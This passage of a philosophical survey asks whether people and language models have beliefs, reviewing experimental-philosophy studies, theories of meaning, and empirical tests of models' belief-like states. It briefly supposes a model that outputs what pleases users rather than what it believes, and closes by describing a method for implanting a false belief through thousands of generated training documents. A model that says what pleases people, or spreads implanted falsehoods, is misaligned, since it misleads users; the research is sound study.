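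To test this, they changed either the story or the question. In the new stories, Karen tells her friends that she can't deny the evidence that the earth goes round the sun, and Cassie helps dogs that can't do the sums by barking the answers. Another group read the original stories but was asked whether Karen or Cassie "at least on some level" *thinks* that the claim is true. The experiment with Karen had 329 participants and the one with Cassie had 322.

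| Story and question | Knows | Believes or thinks | Knows but does not believe or think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karen, original | 45% | 11% | 37% |
| Karen endorses the claim | 82% | 61% | 29% |
| Karen, "at least on some level" thinks | 47% | 66% | 12% |
| Cassie, original | 48% | 48% | 16% |
| Cassie helps other dogs | 67% | 66% | 16% |
| Cassie, "at least on some level" thinks | 49% | 70% | 8% |

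The first and third rows both concern Karen, but six times as many people attributed a belief to her when the question changed. The difference also appeared when 100 new participants answered both questions about one of the characters. For Karen, 20 per cent said that she believed the claim and 52 per cent that she thought it on some level. For Cassie, the figures were 46 and 68 per cent. Buckwalter and colleagues conclude that ordinary speakers take knowledge to require belief, but only thin belief.

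People might agree with almost any statement qualified by "on some level". To test this, the researchers described Sloan, who has attended no classes and picks the right answer to an astronomy question at random. Adding the phrase didn't lead most people to count his guess as a belief. Only 28 per cent said that on some level he thinks it is the right answer, which was not significantly more than the 23 per cent who said that he believes it.

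But the phrase "at least on some level" does make people more willing to attribute a mental state to someone who comes close to having it. In a follow-up with 64 people, 80 per cent said that "at least on some level" Karen *knows* that the earth goes round the sun, compared with 47 per cent for the plain question in the main experiment. The rise for belief may likewise be partly due to the phrase rather than to a second sense of "believe". Stich could explain the results with a single sense. On this explanation, participants take "at least on some level" to mean that a rough match is enough, and Karen's state roughly matches the belief that most of us would express by saying that the earth goes round the sun. It leads her to the same exam answer, though not to the same conclusions elsewhere. Sloan's guess, by contrast, has almost nothing in common with an astronomer's belief.

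The original Karen story also has a problem, because it says outright that she holds the opposite view. The 11 per cent may mainly show that the other readers noticed this. Buckwalter and colleagues acknowledge the problem and add that the story might suggest a religious sense of "believe", though they found no sign that religious participants answered differently.

A post on Schwitzgebel's blog, *Problematizing b condition on knowledge* (2013), finds more agreement in these studies than their authors do. On its reading, a person must register something in some way to know it, but she need not live by it. For an inferential-role theorist, this means that people don't require a state to play the whole role of a belief before they call it one, and that drawing the right inferences isn't always enough. Michael can reason about the bill as well as anyone, but we hesitate to attribute the belief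 to him because he doesn't vote for the bill.

### Do people think of beliefs as inner causes?

Stich's definition assumes that ordinary speakers think of beliefs as inner states that help cause what people say and do. Many philosophers and psychologists assume this too, often citing a 1963 paper by Davidson. Curry (2018), in *Beliefs as inner causes*, reviewed two large bodies of psychological research and found no evidence for this assumption.

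Curry relies on the philosopher Ned Hall's distinction between two kinds of causation. One event depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. One event produces another if it helps bring it about, usually through some mechanism. If a plant dies because the gardener forgot to water it, its death depends on his forgetting, but his forgetting is not one of the processes that killed it. Nearly everyone agrees that Ben's trip to the bakery depends on his belief. It is less clear whether Ana thinks of his belief as part of the mechanism that moved his legs. She may mean that Ben is disposed to act, think and feel as if the bakery were open, which fits the account of belief Gilbert Ryle proposed in 1949.

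At about the age of four, most children become able to say that someone else has a false belief. Children who can do this also tend to reason better about what would have happened if things had been different. But this is reasoning about how one thing depends on another, so it doesn't show that children think of beliefs as producing behaviour. Curry knows of no experiment in this field designed to test whether they do.

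The other body of research is about how people explain behaviour. The psychologist Bertram Malle found that people explain intentional actions differently from accidental ones. "The boy cried out because he felt a pain" gives a cause, while "The boy cried out because he believed it would get his mother's attention" gives his reason. Even preschool children explain nearly all intended actions by what the person believes or wants, and use physical explanations only for movements such as being blown over by the wind.

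Curry thinks these findings fit Ryle's view better than Davidson's. He makes a good case that the usual assumption lacks evidence, but the findings seem to me compatible with both views. Davidson also held that beliefs give people's reasons, and he added that explaining an action by a reason involves pointing to a cause. Someone who mentions the boy's reason has not said whether it helped cause the cry.

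If Curry is right, Stich could keep the comparison with the speaker and drop the inner cause. Ana would then be saying that Ben is disposed to act, think and feel much as she would if she were ready to say that the bakery was open. Hewson's participants may have had something like this in mind when they answered "same", since Tom and Dick would say and do the same things. Brandom's version of the inferential-role account needs no change, because a commitment is not an inner cause. The causal version needs no change either, as long as it is a theory of what makes a state a belief and not of what speakers have in mind when they report one.

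*How Beliefs are like Colors* (Curry, 2021) uses an analogy with colour to distinguish the beliefs that people attribute to one another from the inner states that some cognitive scientists call beliefs. Surfaces that reflect light differently can look the same colour, and the same image can look different to different people. A famous photograph of a striped dress looks white and gold to about 60 per cent of people and blue and black to about 30 per cent. The colours people see are therefore not simply the properties that physicists measure, though both are worth studying. Curry also claims that there would be no believers if nobody attributed beliefs. The experiments don't support a claim that strong, and a dog that had never met a person would presumably still chase squirrels up trees.

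Surveys of this kind are evidence about the ordinary concept of belief, and so about what belief reports mean. Even then, we can't just count the answers. Buckwalter and colleagues mention earlier studies in which 10 to 20 per cent of people were willing to say that someone knows something false, but most philosophers have not concluded that people can know falsehoods. The answers are even weaker evidence about the states themselves. Even if most English speakers agreed that Cassie believes that 2 + 2 = 4, she might just be reacting to some movement her owner makes after the fourth bark, and someone would have to test her to find out.

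## Do a language model's sentences license attributing beliefs to it?

A dog gives us plenty of behaviour to interpret but no sentences, whereas a chatbot often gives us little besides sentences. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025) describe someone asking a chatbot whether any mammals can fly. It answers that bats are mammals and can fly. If Ben had told Ana this, she would readily report that he believes bats are mammals. Whether she can say the same of the chatbot depends on how its words were produced and on what she would be claiming.

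### From prompt to answer

A language model is an artificial neural network that estimates which piece of text is likely to come next. Software splits the user's prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers called a vector. As Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, these vectors start out generic, but the network adjusts them over many layers based on the surrounding tokens. It uses the adjusted vectors to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

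Developers train the network on a vast amount of text, adjusting its connections so that it gives a higher probability to the tokens that came next. To make a chatbot, they train it further on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its answers.

The program does not always pick the most probable token. Suppose each year is a single token, and when Ana asks when an obscure botanist died, the model gives 1871 a probability of 50 per cent, 1872 30 per cent and 1874 20 per cent. A setting called the temperature, *T*, changes these probabilities by raising each to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The program picks 1871 half of the time at a temperature of 1, about two-thirds of the time at 0.5, and about 42 per cent of the time at 2. If Ana asks repeatedly in new conversations, she will probably get more than one date.

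### Removing the quotation marks

Applied to the chatbot, the disquotation principle gives the following argument:

1. The chatbot outputs "Bats are mammals" in answer to a question.
2. In doing so, it sincerely and reflectively assents to the sentence, as a normal speaker of English.
3. Anyone who does this believes that bats are mammals.
4. So the chatbot believes that bats are mammals.

Nobody disputes the first step, and the third is the principle itself. Each qualification in the second step gives a reason to doubt it. A normal speaker means by "bat" what other people mean by it, but some philosophers deny that a chatbot means anything. Reflection is also hard to establish. Many models now generate reasoning steps before they answer, but Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the validity of these steps can have surprisingly little to do with whether the answer is correct. Some models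 did better after training on nonsensical steps.

Sincerity causes the most trouble, because we may have to know whether the chatbot has beliefs before we can tell whether it is sincere. We also can't count every answer as sincere, because the chatbot would then believe that the botanist died in 1871 and, a minute later, that he died in 1872. We would say a person who answered like this was guessing.

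The linguist David Schlangen (2025) sets out two opposing arguments from the premise that assertion requires personhood. One is that language models don't assert because they are not persons, and the other is that they do assert and must therefore be persons. We can't use the shared premise to decide which conclusion to accept.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever try to avoid the question of sincerity by starting from what people ordinarily say. According to Millière and Buckner, they argued in 2025 that we reliably and literally describe chatbots as answering questions. On this argument, answering is an action that requires beliefs and intentions, so whatever justifies us in saying that a chatbot answers also justifies attributing these to it. But we also say that a calculator gave the wrong answer or that a satnav told us to turn left, and few people think this commits them to saying that these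 devices have intentions. Cappelen and Dever can reply that a chatbot's answers are far more varied and responsive than a calculator's. They are, but then the range of the chatbot's behaviour supports the attribution, and our use of the word "answer" adds little support.

If the second step fails, it doesn't follow that the chatbot has no beliefs. The principle then leaves it where it left the dog.

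### One sentence under Stich's comparison

On Stich's account, "The chatbot believes that bats are mammals" is true if the chatbot is in a belief state similar enough to the one that would normally lead Ana to say "Bats are mammals". The fact that both produce the same words is only a small part of the evidence for this similarity. The table applies his three kinds of similarity to a chatbot that handles only text.

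| Similarity | What Ana and the chatbot have in common | What is missing or in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Causal pattern | Asked whether bats are birds, both answer no | No bat ever prompts the chatbot's sentence, which leads only to more text |
| Ideological | Both will add that bats have fur and suckle their young | Whether these further sentences express beliefs either |
| Reference | Both got the word "bat" from people who use it for bats | Whether a word can refer to bats for a system that has met only text |

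Context determines how much the gaps matter. If Carl wants help with his biology homework and asks whether the chatbot thinks bats are birds, Ana can tell him that it believes they are mammals. He only wants to know what it will write, much as the television producers only wanted to know what Alice would say about Einstein's equation. Ana's answer would be more misleading if Carl wanted a system to notice bats in his attic.

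The gap in the first row is also getting smaller. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that some models process images as well as text, and that Google has connected one to a robotic arm that can fetch a bag of crisps. An argument that relies on the lack of eyes and hands does not apply to these systems.

A more basic difficulty is that Stich's definition compares one *belief state* with another, so it can help us decide which belief the chatbot has if it has any. An encyclopedia page also contains "Bats are mammals" among many true sentences about bats, but nobody attributes beliefs to the page. Nothing in it interacts with anything else as a belief would. The chatbot is a better candidate because its answers vary with the questions and with what Ana has already told it. Stich treats causal patterns as the basic kind of similarity, so he could accept a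 rough match between them as enough for a belief state, but we would first have to know what inside the chatbot is supposed to match Ana's belief.

### Inferences learned from text

Yuzuki Arai and Sho Tsugawa think that Brandom's theory suits language models better than theories based on truth or reference. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) contrasts these models with older AI programs, whose designers wrote the rules of logic into them. A language model learns from text to go from "A is an apple" to "A is a fruit". Arai and Tsugawa count this as a material inference because it does not use the extra premise that all apples are fruit.

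A defender of the causal version might welcome this too, but not every step from one piece of text to another is an inference. Given "Curiosity killed the", a model will produce "cat", and so will most people, without drawing any conclusion about cats. Ana can try to rule out this kind of habit by making up a word. If she writes that a florn is a kind of bat and the chatbot concludes that florns suckle their young, the chatbot can't be repeating a sentence about florns. The test doesn't show how the chatbot reached that conclusion, or whether it would do as well if she worded the question differently.

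Block's version of the theory also requires the role to extend from perception to action, which Millière and Buckner say a language model lacks in any straightforward sense. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied to such worries in 2022 that some meaningful concepts, such as that of a perpetual motion machine, refer to nothing in the world. These concepts get their meaning from their links to other concepts, and text is full of evidence about those links. The reply is persuasive for the concept of a perpetual motion machine but less so for the concept of a bat, because people can see and catch bats.

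The word "and" should be an easy case for Piantadosi and Hill, because it doesn't refer to anything. Someone who understands it can go from two sentences to their conjunction, and from the conjunction to either sentence. Hattangadi and Schoubye reply that following this pattern is not enough. An electronic component called an AND-gate follows it too, and its two states might be on and off or bright and dim. We can also choose what the states stand for so that the same gate computes "or".

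| Inputs | Output | If 1 means true and 0 means false | If 1 means false and 0 means true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | true, true: true | false, false: false |
| 1, 0 | 0 | true, false: false | false, true: true |
| 0, 1 | 0 | false, true: false | true, false: true |
| 0, 0 | 0 | false, false: false | true, true: true |

The third column is the pattern for "and", and the fourth is the one for "or". Hattangadi and Schoubye conclude that a model's "and" means conjunction only if the sentences it joins already express something true or false, and they deny that those sentences do.

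The example shows that a single pattern alone settles very little, but role theorists never claimed otherwise. On their view, the joined sentences get their content from their own roles, so demanding another source for that content rejects the theory without refuting it. A sign of which state the system treats as acceptance would help us choose between the two columns. The gate provides no such sign, but a chatbot that outputs some sentences in answer to questions and rejects others provides at least some evidence.

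### Who answers for the claim?

In Brandom's version, a believer has commitments, and other people can hold her to them. Arai and Tsugawa find something similar in the way developers use human rankings. The developers train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score *r*. If people preferred answer *a* to answer *b*, the training reduces the quantity

−ln σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

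If the reward model gives *a* a score of 3 and *b* a score of 1, this quantity is about 0.13. If it reverses the scores, the quantity is about 2.13, and training changes the reward model more. The developers then adjust the language model to produce answers that score highly. Arai and Tsugawa regard a low ranking as a sanction, like the disapproval that teaches a child not to say certain things. They propose that what is true or correct for a chatbot depends on its exchanges with people.

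This explains how a chatbot acquires its habits, but not what would make its claims correct. Suppose the people who rank the answers all think bats are blind. They will reward the false answer "Bats are blind". On Brandom's account, no group of raters keeps the official score, and a zoologist who reads the answer will count it as a claim without entitlement. Arai and Tsugawa mention Brandom's warning against confusing what people do with what they ought to do. They also leave open whether language models are rational in the sense his theory requires, and they notice a mismatch between his separate, sentence-like commitments and the continuous numbers in a network.

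Poibeau (2026), in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, draws on Brandom for a different purpose. He argues that even if a model's words refer successfully, its claims may still be false or unstable, so the debate about reference leaves factuality largely open. He proposes considering assertion, commitment and accountability instead. His argument fits the botanist example, in which "botanist" and "1871" may refer correctly, but the chatbot faces no consequences if Ana relies on the date and it is wrong.

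According to one commitment theory of assertion, which Cappelen and Dever (2021) discuss in *Making AI Intelligible*, someone who asserts a claim commits herself to withdrawing it on any later occasion if it turns out to be untrue. When Ana shows the chatbot a photograph of the botanist's gravestone, it may well take back the date. But the conversation doesn't alter the network's connections, so the next user may get the wrong date again unless someone passes the correction on. Ben, by contrast, would have to withdraw his claim in front of everyone he had told. Cappelen and Dever are willing to adapt such theories for machines, for instance by dropping features that belong only to human speech.

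*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025), however, argues that current models cannot treat their hearers with the respect that assertion requires, and therefore don't understand what it is for an English sentence to be true. *Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* likewise concludes that models conform to regularities without responding to norms.

Ana can still keep score for the chatbot by noting that one answer commits it to others. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) similarly treats a model's answers as obliging it not to deny certain other claims. But her scorekeeping may be one-sided. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) points out that when a text claims more than its evidence supports, readers use the claim as a premise in their own reasoning, and its producer never has to account for the result.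 If Ana repeats the date in an article, she is certainly committed to it.

### The argument that the sentences mean nothing

Hattangadi and Schoubye would object that Ana has nothing to score, because the chatbot has not said anything. They argue that words mean something on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions and beliefs about language. On their view, language models can't have these, so the models' outputs are meaningless.

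To support the claim about intentions, Hattangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees something in a window, takes it for an animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." The object is a cricket bat, as everyone else can see. Most people would call her statement false, even though her hearers could easily interpret it in a way that makes it true. Her intention therefore helps determine what she said. They extend the point to all words, since any string of letters could belong to endlessly many possible languages. On their view, Sita has the intention if her concept of the animal explains why she used the word, even if she never thinks about the intention.

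Those who deny that a model has anything of this kind give several reasons. The model's tokens often don't correspond to meaningful units. The letters "bat" receive the same vector whether the text is about animals or cricket. The same type of network can process protein sequences or brain scans, so nothing in it seems to represent that its input is language. And developers train the model only to predict tokens.

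The claim about "bat" holds only for the initial vectors. Arai and Tsugawa note that "bank" receives different vectors in texts about rivers and texts about money, and these later vectors influence which words come next. An inner state that differs between the two meanings and explains the choice of words seems at least to begin to meet Hattangadi and Schoubye's own standard. The point about training is also weak. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring that a model does nothing but predict tokens from the fact that it was trained to predict them.

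Hattangadi and Schoubye can still say that we could interpret the later vectors in many ways, but we could say the same about the activity of Sita's neurons. They need something that ties her concept to bats and that the network lacks.

One candidate is a history of use, and Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that models have this. They imagine that Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this to her teacher, she says something false about Peano, since the proof was Gödel's. She can refer to him because she got the name from people who used it for him, although her only belief about him is wrong. A model's training text consists of words with just such histories. (Burge's patient owed the meaning of "arthritis" to his community in a similar way.)

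Hattangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others have. In Kripke's example, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to his pet aardvark does not thereby refer to the emperor. According to Millière and Buckner, Steffen Koch replied in 2025 that a model doesn't need this intention because its developers built it to continue past patterns of use, and Jessica Pepp denies that borrowing a name requires an intention at all. Koch's reply seems adequate on this limited point, because the intention's role was to keep new uses in line with old ones, and training can do that without a mental state.

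That reply would give the chatbot's sentence a meaning without giving the chatbot a belief, a distinction Goldstein and Levinstein insist on. Someone who knows no French can read French sentences aloud from a phonetic script, and whether the sentences mean anything when he says them is a separate question from whether he has beliefs. The distinction also limits what Hattangadi and Schoubye can show. They reach their conclusion partly by denying that a model has intentions and beliefs about language, so the conclusion isn't independent evidence that it has no beliefs.

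Hattangadi and Schoubye still have to explain why a chatbot's outputs seem meaningful, and their explanation resembles Quine's view of belief reports. If an ant left a trail in the sand that looked like "A bat is stuck in the window", Sita would naturally read it as a sentence, pretending that a competent speaker had written it. They think that we do the same with chatbots and often learn something true as a result.

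### New names

If a language model's words get their meaning from the text it learned from, the model might be like a photocopier, which produces meaningful pages without intending anything. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald call a view of this kind bibliotechnism and defend it up to a point. They then raise a problem for it, which Millière and Buckner describe. Models seem able to invent names, for example for parts of a picture they have made from keyboard characters.

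Suppose a chatbot draws a dragon in this way and calls its left horn Zib. Ana asks for a longer Zib, and in the next version the left horn is longer. Nobody had used the word for this horn before, so it didn't inherit its reference from earlier uses. If "Zib" refers to the horn, the obvious explanation is that the chatbot intended to name it. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that a model can have such an intention if attributing beliefs and intentions to it is the most manageable way to explain what it does.

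Hattangadi and Schoubye can say that Ana supplied the meaning when she read the label. But the chatbot lengthened the correct horn, so her interpretation can't be the whole explanation.

The explanation may not have to mention an intention. A factory machine may stamp a new serial number on each engine. The number refers to that engine, although nobody has used it before and the machine intends nothing. The comparison isn't exact, because engineers planned the numbering system, while nobody at the AI company planned anything about dragons. But it shows that a new name can refer even if whatever produced it had no intention. Pepp proposes something in between, a basic ability to have a particular object in mind, which a model might have without beliefs or intentions.

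The argument therefore counts against treating models as mere copiers, but it doesn't establish that they have beliefs about bats. Attributing those beliefs would need the same kind of explanatory support as attributing the intention to name a horn.

### Maps of words that line up

Anders Søgaard argued in 2022 that models learn more than which sentences follow from which. The vectors for a language's words form a map much like Churchland's spaces, with related words close together. In Hattangadi and Schoubye's summary of his argument, the maps for different languages have nearly the same shape, which also resembles the structure of what people perceive and of physical space. If "red" is closer to "orange" than to "blue" on the English map, "rouge" should be closer to "orange" than to "bleu" on the French one. A natural explanation is that English and French speakers talk about the same world,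 and what they write reflects its structure.

Goldstein and Levinstein cite related findings. Researchers found that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same internal features respond to a concept in English, French and Chinese, and that parts specific to each language handle only the last step. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested GPT-3, an earlier model that had never processed an image. After they gave it a few examples that paired names for reddish colours with the numbers computers use to display them, it could match names and numbers for blues. They also gave it grids of zeros containing a single 1 and told it in a few cases which direction the 1 was in. It then named directions that the examples had left out, even when Patel and Pavlick had rotated the whole grid.

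These results suggest how a map of words could come to be about something. Once a few points are linked to the world, the map's structure can determine what many of the others represent. Structure alone would not be enough. The five floors of a building have the same order as the days from Monday to Friday, but they don't represent those days. Goldstein and Levinstein agree that other conditions, such as causal links, are also needed.

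Hattangadi and Schoubye think that Søgaard's argument has the same faults as Piantadosi and Hill's. They also give an example that seems to count against it, in which a community's language, English*, has the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings, and its texts have exactly the same statistics as ours. A network trained on those texts would end up identical to one trained on ours, so they conclude that such networks aren't sensitive to meaning at all. But by the same reasoning, Oscar isn't sensitive to what "water" means, since his double on Twin Earth is just like him inside. It is also doubtful that people whose words had wildly different meanings could write the same texts, since people who used "bat" for teapots would use the word in different sentences.

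The alignment argument is better evidence about concepts than about beliefs. A map that puts "bat" near "mammal" may also put "whale" near "fish", since people often mention whales and fish together. We can't tell from the distances which sentence the model accepts, "Bats are mammals" or "Whales are fish".

### What Goldstein and Levinstein leave open

Goldstein and Levinstein defend the claim that models represent the world against three kinds of sceptic. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a clever octopus that listens in on messages between two people on separate islands and learns to imitate them. The octopus has never seen anything on land, so they argue that it couldn't understand a message about a new catapult. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a capable enough octopus could form hypotheses about what lies behind the messages, much as scientists do about things too small to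 see. They add that a causal chain runs from catapults to messages about them, and from those messages to the octopus.

Other sceptics call language models "stochastic parrots", because their training rewards them only for predicting text. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world may be a good way to predict text about it. Some grasp of physics, for example, makes it easier to continue a physics textbook. A third objection is that models only memorise. In response, Goldstein and Levinstein cite a network that learned to add as we do on a clock face, where 9 + 5 is 2. It first memorised the sums in its training data and failed on others, but with more training it acquired a general method.

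The replies to the octopus and the parrot show mainly that training on text doesn't rule out representation. The clock result shows that a network can do more than memorise, though it covers only one narrow task. The replies and the clock result don't establish that a model has beliefs, and Goldstein and Levinstein don't claim they do.

Goldstein and Levinstein also consider an argument based on Grace Helton's view that nobody has a belief unless they can change it in response to strong evidence. A chatbot's connections are frozen after training, so it seems unable to change anything. They reply that it can still respond to evidence within a conversation. If Ana proves that the botanist died in 1874, the chatbot can use that date for the rest of the conversation, but it will have lost the information when she starts a new one. They compare this to a person who forgets. The comparison is generous,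 because people usually keep some of what they learn, but Helton's condition doesn't include a minimum time that a change has to last.

Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether models are disposed to act in the right way. Many philosophers think that neither beliefs nor desires can exist without the other, and it is hard to say what a chatbot wants. The best evidence for goals comes from models that work as programming agents. They divide a job into steps, write code, run tests, and try something else when a test fails. But the user sets the goal, and Goldstein and Levinstein note that these agents typically begin each session with no memory of the last.

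In their view, the most serious threat is that small changes in a prompt's wording can produce very different behaviour. They suggest two possible answers. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Or the model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes output things it doesn't believe.

Both answers would change what Ana can report. If each conversation has its own agent, she can attribute a belief about bats only to the chatbot she is talking to now, and Carl may be talking to a different one. If the model says whatever pleases people, it may still have stable beliefs, but its sentences are poor evidence of them because they lack the sincerity that the disquotation principle requires.

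### Belief with an asterisk

Some philosophers prefer to describe models without first deciding whether they have beliefs. Eric Schwitzgebel writes "belief*", with an asterisk, for a belief-like state in a machine that may not be a belief in the full sense. David Chalmers speaks of quasi-beliefs. A system has a quasi-belief that bats are mammals if its behaviour makes it interpretable as believing this, whether or not it really does. Chalmers also wants researchers to look inside models for what Millière and Buckner call generalized propositional attitudes, which would play some of the roles of beliefs and desires without having all the features of human ones.

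The asterisk is a useful warning, but we still have to say which features of belief the state has and which it lacks. Quasi-belief has a definite condition, which is that Ana can use the language of belief to predict what the chatbot will do. Whether this leaves anything unanswered depends on one's theory of belief. If having beliefs is just a matter of being interpretable in this way, a quasi-belief is simply a belief. Stich could treat it as a match in some respects, which is enough for Carl and his homework. Brandom would say that something is still missing, because Ana can find the chatbot interpretable even if it hasn't taken on a commitment.

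A single sentence is not enough to establish even a quasi-belief. If the chatbot says once that the botanist died in 1871, but would have given another year half of the time, it may be uncertain about the date or have no view, and the best interpretation is not that it quasi-believes he died in 1871. The answer about bats looked more secure than the one about the botanist, but Ana has heard it only once.

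## Do a language model's states behave like beliefs in inference and action?

Ana can learn little from one answer about what the chatbot believes, if it believes anything. She could ask it about bats in many ways, see what else it concludes, and set it a task that depends on the answer. She could also record the activity of every artificial neuron while it answers, which she can't do with Ben. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, recommend looking inside the model because the usual ways of getting people to reveal their beliefs don't work on language models.

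One way to encourage people to report their beliefs honestly is to pay them for accurate forecasts. Suppose Ana asks Ben how likely it is that the bakery is open, and he announces a number *x* between 0 and 1. She pays him 1 − (1 − *x*)² pounds if it is open and 1 − *x*² pounds if it isn't. If Ben is 70 per cent sure it is open, he can expect an average of 79 pence by announcing 0.7, but only 70 pence by announcing 1. However confident he is, he can expect the most money by announcing his actual degree of confidence. A chatbot can't receive the money, and it's unclear whether it would care about it.

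Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal state that distinguishes sentences the model treats as true from those it treats as false, and that helps determine its output. They propose four requirements, which a state can meet to varying degrees.

| Requirement | What it demands | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The marks are mostly right where we know the answers and expect the model to | "Bats are mammals" gets the mark for true |
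| Coherence | The marks are consistent, and cover rewordings and logical combinations | "Bats are not mammals" gets the mark for false |
| Uniformity | One way of reading the marks works for every subject | The same method works for "Lima is in Peru" |
| Use | The marks help determine what the model outputs | Changing the mark changes its answers about bats |

Use and coherence are the requirements that concern inferential role. Use corresponds to the last part of Block's causal role, where a belief helps produce what the believer does, although a chatbot mostly just produces text. Coherence concerns how a state fits with others, but it doesn't require the ability to make inferences. Stich's Dave⁸, for example, can't make even the simplest inference, but his beliefs may be perfectly consistent.

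Accuracy concerns a state's relation to the world. Herrmann and Levinstein include it because they want beliefs to explain why models perform so well, and they compare it to Davidson's principle that we can't interpret someone unless we assume she is mostly right. Accuracy helps only with questions we can answer ourselves, so we can't use it to identify a model's beliefs about free will. Uniformity is mainly useful to whoever does the measuring. A person's brain might store beliefs about numbers and beliefs about cities differently, and we would still call them all beliefs.

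The four requirements help determine whether a state is a belief, but they don't settle what the belief is about. Researchers supply the sentence and assume the model interprets it as they do. Hattangadi and Schoubye, who deny that a model's words mean anything, could reply that the mark attaches to a meaningless string.

### Sixteen questions about one patient

If Ana knows that Ben thinks there is a 15 per cent chance of rain, she can predict which bets on the weather he will accept. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) test whether a single number can predict a language model's behaviour in the same way. They gave nine models three kinds of case, with 500 cases of each kind. In the first, the model reads a patient's medical and personal details and considers whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads part of a game of Werewolf,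 in which most players try to work out who the werewolves are, and considers whether a particular player is one. In the third, it forecasts which of two groups in a social science experiment will score higher.

Smolin and Wilder asked 16 separate questions about each case. Three were about probabilities, and the other 13 called for a decision. One of the 13 was simply whether to screen the patient, and the other 12 described the stakes in three different ways. Suppose a bet wins *r* points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise. Someone who thinks the probability of disease is *p* should accept if *pr* is greater than 1 − *p*, that is, if *p* is greater than 1/(*r* + 1). The table shows what someone who puts the probability at 15 per cent should do.

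| Points the bet can win | Same stakes as a cost | Same stakes as a threshold | Bet or screen at 15%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Missing the disease is 2 times as bad as needless screening | 33.3% | no |
| 4 | 4 times as bad | 20% | no |
| 9 | 9 times as bad | 10% | yes |
| 19 | 19 times as bad | 5% | yes |

They then inferred a degree of belief, *z*, for each case from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. A single number could encode any behaviour at all if they allowed any link between the two, so they required a higher *z* always to make a "yes" more likely. For decisions, the link was

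logit Pr(yes | *z*) = α + β logit(*z*), where logit(*z*) = ln(*z*/(1 − *z*)) and β is greater than 0.

The model is as likely to say yes as no when logit(*z*) is −α/β, and β determines how sharply its behaviour changes around that point. If α is 2 and β is 1, that point is at a *z* of about 12 per cent, and the model says yes about 65 per cent of the time when *z* is 20 per cent. If α is 8 and β is 4, the point is the same, but the model says yes about 92 per cent of the time when *z* is 20 per cent.

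For the most capable models, the formula worked well on cases that Smolin and Wilder had not used to fit it. They predicted the 13 decisions from the three answers about likelihood, and those answers from the decisions. Their predictions put two cases in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. Using two numbers for each case instead of one made almost no difference. The formula also predicted decisions well when they fitted it to two of the three ways of describing the stakes, or two of the three kinds of case, and tested it on the third.

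Weaker models did much worse. They often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to recommend screening at the same stakes. In the strongest models this difference largely disappeared, and the probability estimate they gave in answer to one question had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all their other answers together. Smolin and Wilder ordered the models by their scores on a capability index, not by age, so this isn't a clean comparison of older and newer models. They do conclude, though, that describing early models as having beliefs is not necessarily productive.

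For the strongest models, these results greatly reduce the threat that Goldstein and Levinstein took most seriously, sensitivity to prompt wording, at least for decisions of this kind. On Stich's account, the strong models' steadiness makes them similar to a careful doctor who says "15 per cent". It doesn't necessarily make them more like most people, who also choose differently when someone rewords a question. A weak model's reluctance to bet may even be one way it resembles people.

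One state seems to lead to many suitable decisions, which an inferential-role theorist would count as evidence of belief. But the model could have worked out the risk afresh each time, because every question included the patient's details and the model reasoned before it answered. If 16 doctors from the same medical school each answered one of the 16 questions, their answers might fit together just as well, and nobody would say they all came from one belief.

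Smolin and Wilder ran a further experiment that helps with this objection. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about each case five times, then made five separate continuations from each piece of reasoning and asked for a probability in each. About half of the variation in the answers about a given case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Answers also generally predicted other answers better when both followed the same reasoning. The model therefore seems to form an opinion as it reasons, and that opinion affects both its estimates and its decisions. It looks like a belief that belongs to one conversation and lasts as long as its text, one of the possibilities Goldstein and Levinstein suggested.

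The results don't rule out imitation. People who weigh risks carefully have written a great deal, and a model could have learned to answer as one such person would. Consistency also doesn't guarantee good reasoning. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that separates consistency from knowledge by counting whatever answer the model first chooses as correct. Models were not more consistent just because they were larger. Further training on code and mathematics made models more consistent but also led to more logical failures.

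### Teaching a model that cakes bake at 450°F

It is hard to tell inference from imitation when the model may have read the conclusion somewhere. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, reduce this problem by giving a model a false belief that it didn't have before. One of their 24 examples is that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Their method has several steps:

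1. They write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, including background and likely consequences.
2. Another language model writes 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles, academic papers and textbook passages.
3. They mix these with 40,000 ordinary web pages, so that the model doesn't start mentioning cakes in every conversation.
4. They train the model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, to predict all this text, much as its developers first trained it.

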